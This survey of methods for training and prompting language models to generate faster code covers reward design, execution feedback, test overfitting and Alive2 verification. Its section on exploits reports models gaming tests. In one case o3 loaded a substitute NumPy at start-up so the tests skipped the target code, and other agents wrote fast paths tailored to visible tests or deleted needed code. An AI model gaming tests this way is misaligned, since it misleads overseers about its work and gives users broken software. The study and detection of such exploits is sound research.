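| Correct | 1.2 s | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.9 s | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Correct | 0.2 s | 5.00 | 0.90 | 1 |

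The weighted sum gives half a point for correctness and up to half a point for the share of the median time saved, so it gives a fast but useless program about as much as a correct but slow one. The speedup reward avoids that, but it magnifies timing errors on the fastest programs. If the 0.2-second program happens to finish in 0.1 seconds, its reward doubles to 10. The threshold reward doesn't change with that error, but the 0.9-second program would lose its whole reward if it were delayed by 0.15 seconds.

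Each preference pair contains a faster and a slower program for the same problem. Training makes the faster one more likely relative to the slower one, without using a score.

### Speedup behind a correctness gate

An early example comes from Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*. They collected 4.5 million contest submissions in C++, Java and Python, timed the correct ones, and trained the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder with PPO. For contest problems, the reward was

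−1, if the program is incorrect;
(median human time) / (new time) − 1, if it is correct.

Apart from the baseline used to measure speed, this reward is SuperCoder's minus 1, which should make little difference to PPO. Both rewards give a slow program very little credit for being correct. With this reward, a correct program that takes 100 times the median time gets −0.99, hardly more than an incorrect one.

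Contest programs differ a lot from scientific software, so the team had Google's Gemini write 10,000 more problems, each with a supposedly fast and a supposedly slow solution. Because these came without tests or running times, the team trained a second model to score programs by reading them. It gave the faster program the higher score in 93% of held-out pairs. Nothing checks whether the code-writing model's answers to the Gemini problems are correct, so a wrong program that looks fast can earn a high reward. To partly guard against this, Nichols and colleagues used an incorrect program as the "slow" one in 5% of the contest pairs.

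On ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming problems, the model's expected speedup over the benchmark's own solutions rose from 0.9× to 1.6× for serial code and from 1.9× to 4.5× for code that could use eight processor cores. The model also wrote correct programs more often. When asked to rewrite 30 small numerical routines, it achieved an expected speedup above 1× on 26, with a maximum of 22.4×.

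Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, put a limit on what speed can earn. Their reward for Python programs was

The reward is −0.5 if the program doesn't compile, −0.3 if it fails a test, and 0.5 + 0.5 × min((reference time / new time)<sup>k</sup>, 1) if it passes every test.

The reference is the fastest of up to 15 popular human solutions, and k sets how quickly the reward falls for slower programs. The cap prevents a lucky timing from earning a huge reward, but it also gives a model no gain for beating the reference.

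This reward encourages caution. With k = 1, a correct program that takes twice the reference time earns 0.75. Matching the reference time would earn 1, but a failed attempt earns −0.3, so trying to match it raises the expected reward only if the attempt succeeds more than 81% of the time. Under the plain speedup reward, the threshold is 50%.

Yang and colleagues found that, after training, the share of problems four models solved on the first attempt rose by 1.84% to 14.51% in relative terms (from 49.21% to 56.35% for the model that gained most), while typical running times fell by only 0.52% to 10.86%. Between 61% and 72% of the trained models' programs ran faster than the original models' programs for the same problems. But timing noise alone would produce about 50% on this measure, and each comparison covers fewer than 100 problems.

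### Adding speed to correctness

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used a weighted sum to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write and revise Python programs. One part of the reward is for formatting the answer properly. Another is for correctness: 1 for fixing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a correct one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one broken, and −1 for breaking a correct one. The part for speed is

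tanh((old time − new time) / old time),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Halving the running time earns 0.46, but a 100-fold speedup earns only 0.76. (The team used the same formula for memory.)

The formula for speed ignores whether the new program is correct. Suppose all parts of the reward have equal weight, the old program fails its tests, and the sandbox reports the actual running times of failing programs. A new program that prints nothing and stops at once gets a reward of −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26. A correct program that takes three times as long as the old one gets 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, so training would favor the useless program. A larger weight on correctness would prevent this but also make speed matter less.

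After several rounds of revision, the trained model solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 28% for the original model. Its program was faster than every recorded human solution on 8% of the problems, up from 0.67%. But on 7.33% of the problems, its program was correct and slower than every human solution, up from 0.33%. Part of that increase comes from solving more problems, but the share of correct programs that were slower than every human solution also rose, from about 1% to 12%.

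Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the model's wider exploration. The reward may also have contributed, because it compares the new program with the old one rather than with human solutions. A model that turns a failing program into a correct one gets the full correctness bonus even if every human solution is faster.

### Preference pairs

Nichols and colleagues also trained a version of their model on preference pairs, adapting a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let f be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the faster program, and s the factor for the slower one. Training reduces

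−log σ(β × (log f − log s) − μ),

where σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The margin μ is the ratio of the slower time to the faster one, up to a maximum of 3. Without it, a pair of programs that take 1.1 seconds and 1 second would count as much as a pair that take 10 seconds and 1 second.

The method needs no test runs during training, but it rewards only an increase in the faster program's probability relative to the slower one's. Suppose the faster program's probability falls from 10% to 8% and the slower one's from 10% to 2%. Then log f − log s = log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39, which counts as progress even though the model now writes the faster program less often. The lost probability has gone to other programs, some of which may be wrong.

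In both teams' comparisons, training on preference pairs worked better than plain fine-tuning but worse than reinforcement learning. After four rounds of revision, Du and colleagues' models solved 48.3% of problems with fine-tuning, 51.7% with preference pairs and 57.0% with GRPO. On a 100-point scale for speed relative to human solutions, they scored 26.6, 28.5 and 40.8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the GRPO model had first learned from about 2,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that included Gemini's reasoning.

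### A place in the faster half

Chambon and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of rewards. They counted a program as a success only if it passed every correctness test and ranked in the faster half of the correct human solutions to that problem. Their score, strict top-50% pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt meets both conditions. If a model makes 20 attempts at a problem, and 12 are correct but only 7 of those rank in the faster half, its ordinary pass@1 is 60% and its top-50% pass@1 is 35%. They also used stricter thresholds, such as top-30%.

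Training only for correctness produced rather slow programs. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43.5% on ordinary pass@1 but only 18.0% on the top-50% version, which also requires a program to rank in the faster half of human solutions. About 41% of its correct programs were therefore that fast, compared with about 50% expected for randomly chosen human solutions.

#### Tests and timing

Chambon and colleagues first built new tests for 12,275 contest problems from AlphaCode's dataset. For each problem, they drew 15 candidate tests from each of ten model-written input generators. After removing unreliable tests, mislabeled solutions and unsuitable problems, they had 2,723 problems, called DMC-Optim. In 1,302 of these, the running times of human-written solutions varied enough for a speed reward, and the team used 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. The new speed tests have a 95th-percentile running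 time of 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.145 seconds for the original tests.

The choice of training problems made a large difference. A model trained on problems with too little variation in running time had a top-30% score that was 43.5% lower in relative terms.

The timing sandbox ran on separate machines, but its speed still drifted with the workload. The team corrected for this with a linear formula. For example, if human solutions known to take 1 and 2 seconds now take 1.3 and 2.5, the sandbox is multiplying each time by 1.2 and adding 0.1 seconds. A measured time of 1.9 seconds would therefore be corrected to 1.5. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

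#### Where to apply the pressure

Even with good tests, paying correct programs more for shorter running times helped little. Chambon and colleagues then tried applying the pressure at three points: choosing which tests to run, setting time limits during the run, and ranking the program against human solutions afterwards. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training reward | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% |
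|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Shorter running time, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Drop the longest tests, limit time on the rest | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Time limit of 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Rank in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

For the last reward, the team ranked the model's program against human solutions on each speed test and averaged the ranks. A correct program earned the full reward if its average rank was in the top 30%, and any other program earned −1.

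A half-second time limit did nearly as well, and it needs no human solutions for comparison. The 1.9-point gap on the top-50% measure is within the variation the team estimated between training runs. But the limit has to suit the problems. A two-second limit gave a top-50% score of only 22.1%.

#### Why a simple yes or no worked best

The same speed measurement can enter the reward in several ways. Chambon and colleagues compared them on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the ranking against human solutions:

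| How speed enters the reward | Correct | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Part for being correct, more for also being fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Part for being correct, more for each gain in rank | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Weighted sum | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Separate training tasks for correctness and speed | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

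The weighted sum lowered correctness by about ten points, because fast but wrong programs still earned some reward. The drop was much smaller for Meta's larger CWM 32B, whose correctness was 68.3% with a weighted sum and 70.2% with the single reward. Its top-50% scores were almost the same with both. Perhaps a model that usually writes correct programs earns less extra reward from fast, wrong ones.

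A reward that rises with each gain in rank contains more information than a yes-or-no reward, but it did worse. The researchers believe that a coarser reward filters out some of the timing noise before it affects the model. If noise moves a program from the 22nd percentile to the 18th, a continuous reward rises, while a reward for being in the fastest 30% stays the same.

#### Screening rewards before training

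Each training run of the 7-billion-parameter model took 64 GPUs for about a day, and the 32-billion-parameter models took 256 GPUs for a day and a half. Chambon and colleagues therefore built an offline simulator to discard poor rewards before training. It replaces the model's attempts with human solutions whose running times are already known, and checks whether better solutions earn the reward more often. The model learns little from a threshold that almost all or almost none of the programs meet, because nearly every program then gets the same reward.

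Ideally, the chance of a reward rises in step with the quality of the solutions. The further a reward function departed from this pattern in the simulator, the lower the model's top-30% score tended to be after real training, with a rank correlation of −0.83. But the simulator tries only programs that people wrote, so it can't reveal a trick that a model might invent to earn the reward.

#### Changes to GRPO

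When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. With yes-or-no rewards for speed, this can happen in 40% to 50% of groups at the start of training. Chambon and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem to 16, which makes such groups less common. They also used more data per update, which improved top-50% scores by up to 35%.

They also stopped dividing each advantage by its group's standard deviation. Suppose 1 attempt in 16 earns 1 and the others earn −1. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.875 over the group average, and dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 3.87. In a group with eight successes and eight failures, each success has an advantage of 1 with or without the division. Dividing therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of a lone success, whose reward may come from a lucky timing measurement.

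Some versions of GRPO divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. The team instead divided by a fixed length of 32,768 tokens. They also discarded attempts more than 30 updates old, because the sandbox's speed might have changed since. Discarding these attempts improved scores by about 5%.

#### Larger models and other problems

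Training with the top-30% reward raised CWM 32B's top-50% score to 50.4%, from 30.7% after training for correctness on the original tests. Its correctness stayed at about 70%, so the share of its correct programs that ranked in the faster half rose from 44% to about 72%. The new tests alone had raised the score to 35.6%, so most of the gain came from the reward. Scores typically vary by less than two points between repeated training runs, so chance can't explain the gain.

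On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, CWM's correctness fell from 56.4% to 53.9% after speed training, and from 29.8% to 25.8% on the hardest problems. With ten attempts per problem, the overall difference nearly disappeared (66.3% against 65.6%). Chambon and colleagues note that these tests are too short to reward efficient code. The speed-trained model still wrote faster code in 83% of comparisons between each model's median correct program from 20 attempts. That share fell to 66% when the team compared each model's fastest program instead, so repeated sampling recovers some of the speed without speed training.

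#### When the sandbox runs slow

The team also tested how a degraded sandbox would affect CWM's scores by rescaling the recorded times so that the model's programs appeared slower or faster relative to the human ones. They did not slow any machine or retrain any model. In a simulated slow sandbox, the relative gain over correctness-only training grew to between 100% and 200%, depending on the measure. In a very fast one, it shrank to about 15% for the top 50% and 50% to 60% for the top 10%.

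The gain grows because programs from speed training tend to beat the threshold by a wider margin. Suppose the threshold, the human median, is 1 second and the sandbox makes the model's programs look 20% slower. A program that takes 0.9 seconds then appears to take 1.08 and misses the threshold, while one that takes 0.5 seconds appears to take 0.6 and still beats it. The experiment changed only the final scoring, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn from such timings.

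### What the models did to earn the reward

Nichols and colleagues report speedups and pass rates but no search for programs that exploited the reward, although their learned scorer was an obvious place to look. Chambon and colleagues investigated the source of the speedups in CWM's programs. They gave the speed-trained and correctness-trained models 20 attempts each, took the fastest correct program from each model, and had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, classify the difference.

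The speed-trained model won 200 of the 224 problems where the speeds clearly differed. GPT-OSS could classify the reason for the difference in 174 of the 224. In 47% of those, the speed-trained model won through faster input and output, and in 34% through small savings such as tighter loop bounds. Better algorithms, data structures and mathematical shortcuts accounted for about 15%. These shares are uncertain because GPT-OSS identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and the unclassified pairs may include more of the subtle improvements.

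The reward doesn't distinguish between speedups from faster input and those from a new algorithm. The classification covers only programs that passed the tests and groups them by why they are faster. It wasn't designed to find incorrect programs that passed.

Training for speed had one unexpected side effect. Some coding benchmarks require a solution to be a method inside a class, so that the testing software can call it by name. The speed-trained models tended to leave out the class and other parts of the interface, which take a little time to run. DMC-Optim's tests only supply input and compare the output, so omitting them carried no penalty. Chambon and colleagues switched LiveCodeBench to the same kind of test for their evaluation. In practice, the faster program would fail if a programmer's other code called the missing method. The team suggests adding constraints that preserve the interface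 or training the models further in following instructions.

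## Does feedback improve the program or fit it to the tests?

Tests can influence a model's programs without any training. In an execution-feedback loop, the model writes a program, and an automated system compiles and runs it. The system adds any compiler errors, failed tests or running times to the prompt, and the model tries again, for a set number of rounds. Unlike reinforcement learning, this loop doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the feedback when it starts on the next program.

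Feedback can point the model to a real fault or a slow line. But it also reveals something about the tests, and a program that fits those tests may be wrong or slow on other inputs.

### What the model gets back

A profiler records how much time or memory each line of a program uses. *EffiLearner* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) ran Python programs through two profilers and gave the model the results, along with its program, the task description and a test case. In one task, the program had to find the only number in a list that doesn't appear twice. The model's first program counted the occurrences of each number in turn, and the profile showed that this line took 99% of the program's 31-millisecond running time. The revised program combined all the numbers with XOR, which cancels out equal pairs, and took 0.11 milliseconds.

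The XOR version would fail if some number appeared three times, while the first program would still work. But the task rules that out, and the model had the task description, unlike the model that shrank arrays in PIE.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 models on EffiBench. The median cut in average running time was about 10%. StarCoder2-15B was an outlier, with a cut of 87%, from 0.93 to 0.12 seconds. The other 21 models achieved cuts of between 2.9% and 22.2%. These averages include only tasks where both the first and the revised program passed the final tests, so they exclude revisions that broke the program.

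Profiles are also noisy, and reducing the noise takes time. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026), which uses the same loop to study energy use, repeats each measurement 60 times with a 15-second pause between runs. The pauses add up to nearly 15 minutes.

In *PerfCodeGen*, Peng, Gotmare and colleagues (2024) give the model less detailed feedback. If a program fails, they show the model one failed test and ask it to plan a correction. Once a program passes, the model tries to make it faster, and the team measures the new version's running time 12 times on every test. They then tell the model which test was slowest and ask it to improve the program again. If none of the revised programs is correct, the team keeps the fastest correct program from before the revision.

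With eight attempts, this raised the share of HumanEval problems (short Python exercises) on which GPT-4's program was at least 10% faster than the reference solution, from 39.3% to 46.6%. On the harder APPS problems, the share rose from 1.1% to 2.0%, but the reference there was the fastest of, on average, more than 25 solutions per problem. Some of the increase must come from repairing failed programs, since a program's speed counts only if the program is correct.

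Peng and colleagues also compared several ways of asking GPT-3.5 for faster code, with one attempt each:

| Request | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Make the program faster | 19.1% | 44.1% |
| The same, then report whether it worked | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| The same, then name the slowest test | 22.2% | 47.2% |

The percentages are again the share of problems on which the program beat the reference by at least 10%. Naming the slowest test worked best on both sets of exercises, but on HumanEval its lead over the second method is only one problem.

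In the SuperCoder study, Wei and colleagues gave the model compiler errors or test failures after a failed attempt, and put the correct program in the next prompt after a successful one. All three models improved with more rounds, and SuperCoder improved most, though the paper plots these gains without giving numbers in the text.

Refinement can also do harm. Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues (2024) introduced *ECCO*, a benchmark unrelated to the pass-choosing system of the same name. They tried refinement with test results or written comments, as well as prompting with examples and fine-tuning, and most of these methods made the programs less likely to be correct.

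### Information, or just another attempt?

Every round of feedback also gives the model another attempt, and the extra attempt may be what helps. *Compiler generated feedback for Large Language Models* (Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, using Meta's 2023 model for choosing compiler passes. That model writes a list of passes, predicts how many instructions will remain, and writes the code it expects the compiler to produce. The team ran the compiler with that list and gave the model feedback on whether the list was valid and how far off its predictions were.

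The model had been fine-tuned on examples of such feedback, so its weights changed only before the loop began. A second attempt with feedback raised the improvement over -Oz from 2.87% to 3.4%. The most effective feedback covered only the pass list and the instruction counts. Adding the model's predicted code and the compiler's real output reduced the gain from 0.53 to 0.40 percentage points, possibly because errors in the predicted code distracted the model.

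Sampling without feedback worked better. The original model achieved 57% of the autotuner's improvement over -Oz with one attempt, 86% with the best of ten and 98% with the best of 100. Feedback helped when the model could draw only one to three samples, but the advantage was gone by ten samples. In another test, Grubisic and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts over five rounds. When its output was random enough, the original model was ahead from the second round on.

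In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in large software projects. Their benchmark has 102 tasks from ten projects, including NumPy, a library for numerical work in Python. An agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) receives the code and one performance test. It succeeds if its version passes every correctness check and reaches at least 95% of the speed an expert programmer achieved.

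OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 1.96% of tasks with one attempt of up to 400 steps, and on 8.82% with eight attempts of up to 50 steps each. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 4.95% and 11.76%. One reason may be that agents seldom used the extra steps. Even when they could take more than 200, 75% of attempts ended before the hundredth.

The two studies differ in how they choose the best attempt. Grubisic and colleagues compile the user's own program with each pass list and count the instructions, so any user can choose the same way. In GSO, eight attempts count as a success if any of them passes the final tests. A user with only one performance test would sometimes pick the wrong attempt, so repeated sampling would probably help less in practice.

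### Fitting the visible tests

Visible tests are those that guide the model or help to choose among its programs. Held-out tests play no part until the final score. Suppose a program decides whether a number is prime, and the visible tests are 7, 10, 97 and 1,000,003. The original tries every possible divisor in turn. Each of these edits passes all four tests and saves at least a little time:

| Edit | Effect on other inputs |
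|---|---|
| Try only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors | Calls 121 prime, although it is 11 × 11 |
| Store the four known answers and use the old code for anything else | Correct, but no faster |
| Delete the check for numbers below 2 | Calls 1 prime |

The second edit is correct on every input, so even a formal equivalence check would accept it. A tester has to time the program on new inputs to discover that the speedup is false.

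Coding agents do write programs like these. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or visible test cases among the shortcuts for passing tests.

#### Selection is enough

A program can fit the tests even if the model never sees them. Suppose every program a model writes for some task is wrong, but each has a 5% chance of passing the visible tests anyway. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts passes is

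1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>.

That chance is 34% for eight attempts, 64% for twenty and more than 99% for a hundred. The true chance is usually lower because real attempts at the same task tend to be similar, as the clustered failures in PIE suggest.

Picking the fastest program that passes the tests makes a wrong program more likely to be chosen. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. One in seven passing programs is then wrong, so a random choice among the passing programs from twenty attempts is wrong one time in seven, the same as with a single attempt. But if the wrong programs are always faster because they leave out necessary work, choosing the fastest of the twenty gives a wrong program 64% of the time.

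Held-out tests can greatly reduce this. If a wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing them too, running them on the chosen program cuts the 64% to about 3%. In practice, the two sets of tests often miss the same bugs, particularly when one generator wrote both. And if the model gets another attempt after its program fails the held-out tests, those tests are no longer held out.

### Which tests produced the score?

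| System | Used for feedback or selection | Used for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| PIE, best of 8 | All the scoring tests | The same tests |
| SuperCoder, refinement | Failures on the program's tests | Apparently the same tests |
| PerfCodeGen | All the unit tests | The same tests |
| EffiLearner | Open tests | Private tests |
| Meta's feedback model | Pass lists and instruction counts | Instruction counts |
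| GSO, one attempt | One performance test | The full set of tests |

Shypula and colleagues used the same tests to filter PIE's eight samples for correctness and running time and to produce the published scores. SuperCoder's first prompt contains no tests, but refinement returns test failures to the model, and Wei and colleagues describe no separate tests for scoring. Each program has only about nine tests, so a few rounds of refinement could reveal much of the suite if a reported failure includes the input and the expected output.

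Peng and colleagues use the same tests for feedback and scoring. They treat the tests as a given part of the task of writing a fast program, and they warn that their correctness rates can't fairly be compared with those of methods that keep the tests for scoring. GPT-4's 94.5% on HumanEval with eight attempts is therefore the share of problems on which it passed tests that were also used to guide its corrections.

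On HumanEval and MBPP, Huang and colleagues used the original tests in the feedback loop and the larger test sets from the EvalPlus project for the final results. A program that fits only the original tests would therefore probably not count toward their averages.

Using the same tests to select and score programs doesn't prove that the score is inflated. Anupam and colleagues also selected programs with PIE's tests, and their bounded equivalence check found no serious faults. But they checked only ten programs, so they could easily have missed a fault that affects one program in twenty.

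### Exploits in real software

GSO's agents often tailored their code to the one test they could see. In NumPy, o4-mini sped up a function that pads strings, but only for arrays whose shapes matched. Its shortcut failed on the full set of tests. In another project, it replaced a date-formatting function with one that had a fast path for the default monthly format and called the old code for everything else.

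A poor choice of average can reward such shortcuts. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a program that becomes ten times slower on one test and 1,000 times faster on another. The geometric mean of the two speedups, 0.1× and 1,000×, is 10×, which looks like a large improvement. They use the harmonic mean instead, which is about 0.2× in this example.

Some of the gains came from real improvements to the program. When o4-mini was asked to speed up code that counts the frames in TIFF image files, it rewrote the code to follow the file's internal pointers from one frame to the next instead of loading each frame. This reduced the work from O(n²) to O(n), and Shetty and colleagues report a speedup of about 4.2×.

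By November 2025, exploits were common enough for the benchmark's creators to look for them systematically. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each patch with the expert's and judge several times whether it was a genuine optimization, then took the majority answer. On average, 30% of a model's attempts were exploits. The correctness tests rejected some of them, but those that passed made up 18% of all attempts, and as much as 30% for OpenAI's o3.

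*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a longer version of the post, describes four of the patches. In the most elaborate one, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. This file made the tests load a different copy of NumPy with o3's own function inserted, so they never ran the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers certain new classes. Python needs that registration to save objects of these classes to a file, so saving them now fails, but none of the tests checked this.

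In a library for handling datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write code to detect whether a list of row numbers was an unbroken run, because the library can fetch such a run much faster. Its code checks only the first, middle and last numbers. For rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those are 0, 2 and 4, the same as in an unbroken run from 0 to 4. The code therefore returns rows 0 to 4, and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7.

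The fourth patch is harder to judge. GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers with a table of 65,536 precomputed results, one for every possible input and not just those in the tests. But the patch speeds up only the simplest kind of call, and it replaces a standard NumPy function with an ordinary Python one that lacks some of its features. A reviewer might well accept the same table in a cleaner form. Shetty and Jain admit that what counts as an exploit can be surprisingly ambiguous, and the 30% depends on how their rules define one. They checked hundreds of the verdicts by hand.

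### What catches an exploit

About 60% of the exploits passed GSO's correctness tests. The requirement to reach 95% of the expert's speed removed most of those, so only 1% to 5% of all attempts were successful exploits. But if a model succeeds on 10% of tasks and 5% of its attempts are successful exploits, half of its successes are exploits. When Shetty and Jain stopped counting exploits as successes, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

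*EvilGenie* (2025) gives agents contest problems in a setting where they can easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. A language model that read the solutions was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests brought only a minimal improvement. This result may not carry over to code optimized for speed, because the tasks reward only correctness. A subtle mistake like the three-number check is harder to see than a list of stored answers, and it may not be deliberate.

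New tests for an optimization task are easy to create, because running the original program on any input gives the expected output. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates the inputs for its optimization tasks at grading time. It also uses different inputs to check correctness and measure speed, so a function can't store its outputs during the correctness check and return them during the timed run. To stop tricks like o3's, the grader rebuilds the program from source and confirms that the function it times is the one the library calls.

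Fresh inputs reveal a bug only if they are of a kind that triggers it. Random lists would almost never expose the flaw in Claude's three-number check. If a tester draws 1,000 row numbers at random from a million, the last one has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the pattern of an unbroken run, and the middle one has to fit as well. The check therefore almost always gives the right answer, and the test passes. But if the tester takes an unbroken run of 1,000 numbers and changes one at random, the check misses the change 997 times in 1,000. Comparing the result with the original program's then reveals the wrong row.

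## Can a formal proof replace tests during training?

A formal proof can replace tests for short functions, and researchers have trained at least one model this way. A solver covers inputs that a tester might not think of, such as the nearly unbroken runs of row numbers that fool Claude's three-number check. But for many programs the solver reaches no answer, and the researchers have to decide what reward to give those programs.

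### How Alive2 reaches a verdict

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a checker that they built to find bugs in LLVM. Alive2 turns two versions of a function in LLVM's IR into formulas, and its solver, Z3, looks for an input x for which

old(x) is defined, and new(x) is either undefined or different from old(x).

(The full check also compares what the two versions leave in memory.) If no such input exists, Alive2 has proved that the new version is a legal replacement. If Z3 finds one, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample. The result is undecided if Z3 runs out of time or memory, or if the function uses a feature that Alive2 doesn't support.

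Replacing a division with a shift is a common edit in assembly, and it shows both of the definite verdicts. Here the old version is on the left, and `i8` means an eight-bit integer:

```
%r = udiv i8 %x, 2        %r = lshr i8 %x, 1
ret i8 %r                 ret i8 %r
```

`udiv` treats x as an unsigned number, from 0 to 255. Dividing it by 2 drops the last bit and moves the others one place to the right, which is what `lshr` does. The two instructions give the same result for every x, so the edit is proved correct.

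With signed numbers, from −128 to 127, the similar edit fails:

```
%r = sdiv i8 %x, 2        %r = ashr i8 %x, 1
ret i8 %r                 ret i8 %r
```

If x is −1, the division rounds towards zero and returns 0, but the shift returns −1. Z3 needs only one such x to refute the edit. The versions disagree on all 64 odd negative numbers, so tests that use only positive numbers would miss the error.

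Alive2 checks for refinement, so the order of the two versions matters. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, gives an example in which the old function divides x by y, and the new one does the same but returns 8888 when y is zero. Alive2 accepts this change because LLVM leaves division by zero undefined. It rejects the reverse edit and gives y = 0 as the counterexample.

A formal proof can also catch faults that don't change a program's output. LLVM once replaced the sum a + b + c + d with (a + c) + (b + d), so that one instruction could do two additions. It kept the `nsw` flag on each addition, which lets the compiler assume that the addition never overflows. Suppose the numbers are signed eight-bit integers with values 100, −100, 100 and −100. The original running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0, but the new version starts with 100 + 100, which overflows and produces poison. A processor would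 wrap the results around and still get 0, so a test would pass, but a later compiler pass could rely on the flag and break the program.

#### Loops and unsupported code

Alive2 checks loops only up to a chosen number of rounds. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop.

The team also compared functions from five real programs, including the database SQLite, before and after LLVM's optimizations. Of about 24,400 pairs that differed, Alive2 proved 22% correct and refuted 0.3%. More than half of the pairs contained something it didn't support, and about a quarter ran out of time or memory. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. A current version may support more, but these figures suggest how often checks could end undecided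 when training on ordinary software.

### Loops that passed the tests

*LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used Alive2 to check code after a language model had written it. The researchers asked GPT-4 to vectorize 149 short C loops from a standard compiler benchmark, using processor instructions that handle eight integers at a time. For 125 of the loops, GPT-4 produced a version that passed tests on random arrays within 100 attempts.

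The team then checked those 125 in three stages, each applied to the loops that the previous stage had left undecided:

| Method | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2's own loop unrolling | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Unrolling the C code beforehand | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Checking one array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

In total, they proved 57 of the 125 programs correct and refuted 37, so about 30% or more of the programs that had passed the tests were wrong by LLVM's rules. Trying up to 100 versions may have contributed, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

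Some of the 37 might never fail in practice. One of the original loops reads an item from array `c` only when the matching item in `b` is zero or negative. GPT-4's version reads eight items from `c` every time and discards those it doesn't need. That could trigger undefined behavior, for example if `b` is all positive and the caller passes a `c` that is too short. The tests presumably used full-length arrays.

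#### What the proofs assume

To make the proofs manageable, Taneja and colleagues assumed that different arrays never overlap in memory and that the number of loop iterations is a multiple of the vector width. The second assumption can hide a serious fault. If a loop handles eight items at a time and has no code for the remainder, it will write six places past the end of a ten-item array, but it can still be proved correct under this assumption.

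The proofs also cover only one round of the vectorized loop. For example, one of the original loops adds 2 to a number `s` in each round and stores `s * b[i]`. A correct vectorized version starts with the eight values 2, 4, 6, ..., 16 and adds 16 to each of them after every group. If a model added 2 instead of 16, the first eight results would be right and nearly all the others wrong. A check of one round would miss this error, but a test with 16 random numbers would catch it. Lopes and colleagues recommend unrolling far enough to cover two rounds of the vectorized loop. It still makes sense to run tests alongside a bounded proof.

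#### Speed

The 57 proved loops included speedups of 1.1× to 9.4× over code from GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler. GPT-4 did best on loops that a compiler could safely have vectorized but did not. One loop changes `a[i]` and then reads `a[i+1]`, which the next iteration will change. None of the three compilers vectorized it. GPT-4 loaded the old values before overwriting any of them, and its version ran 8.08× as fast as GCC's and 2.09× as fast as Intel's. On simple loops that compilers already vectorize well, GPT-4's code often ran at the same speed or slower.

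### Paying the model for a proof

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) put Alive2 inside the training loop. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to do the work of `instcombine`, an LLVM pass that makes thousands of small local simplifications. The training set had 34,190 functions from the LLVM and GCC test suites, none longer than 2,048 tokens. They tested the model on another 4,386.

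A reward for proofs alone would have taught the model very little. Before training, Alive2 could already prove 73.2% of the model's answers correct, but most of these were copies of the input, and only 1.2% of all the model's answers were estimated to be faster.

In the early stages of training, the reward was therefore

format × (1 + proof × (1 + exact match)) + similarity.

The first three terms are each 0 or 1. "Exact match" means that the answer is identical to `instcombine`'s, and "similarity" measures how closely the two texts resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Among answers in the right format, a wrong one can score almost 2 from similarity, a proved one scores at least 2, and an exact match scores 4. The similarity term gives the model something to learn from while most of its attempts still fail.

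The last stage dropped the comparison with `instcombine` and rewarded speed. If u is the estimated speedup over unoptimized code, the reward was

0, if Alive2 did not prove the answer or u ≤ 1;
min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))<sup>γ</sup>, otherwise.

U is a cap based on `instcombine`'s speedups, and γ is greater than 1, which favors large gains. With U = 3 and γ = 2, a proved 1.5× speedup earns 0.06, a 2× speedup earns 0.25, and a speedup of 3× or more earns 1.

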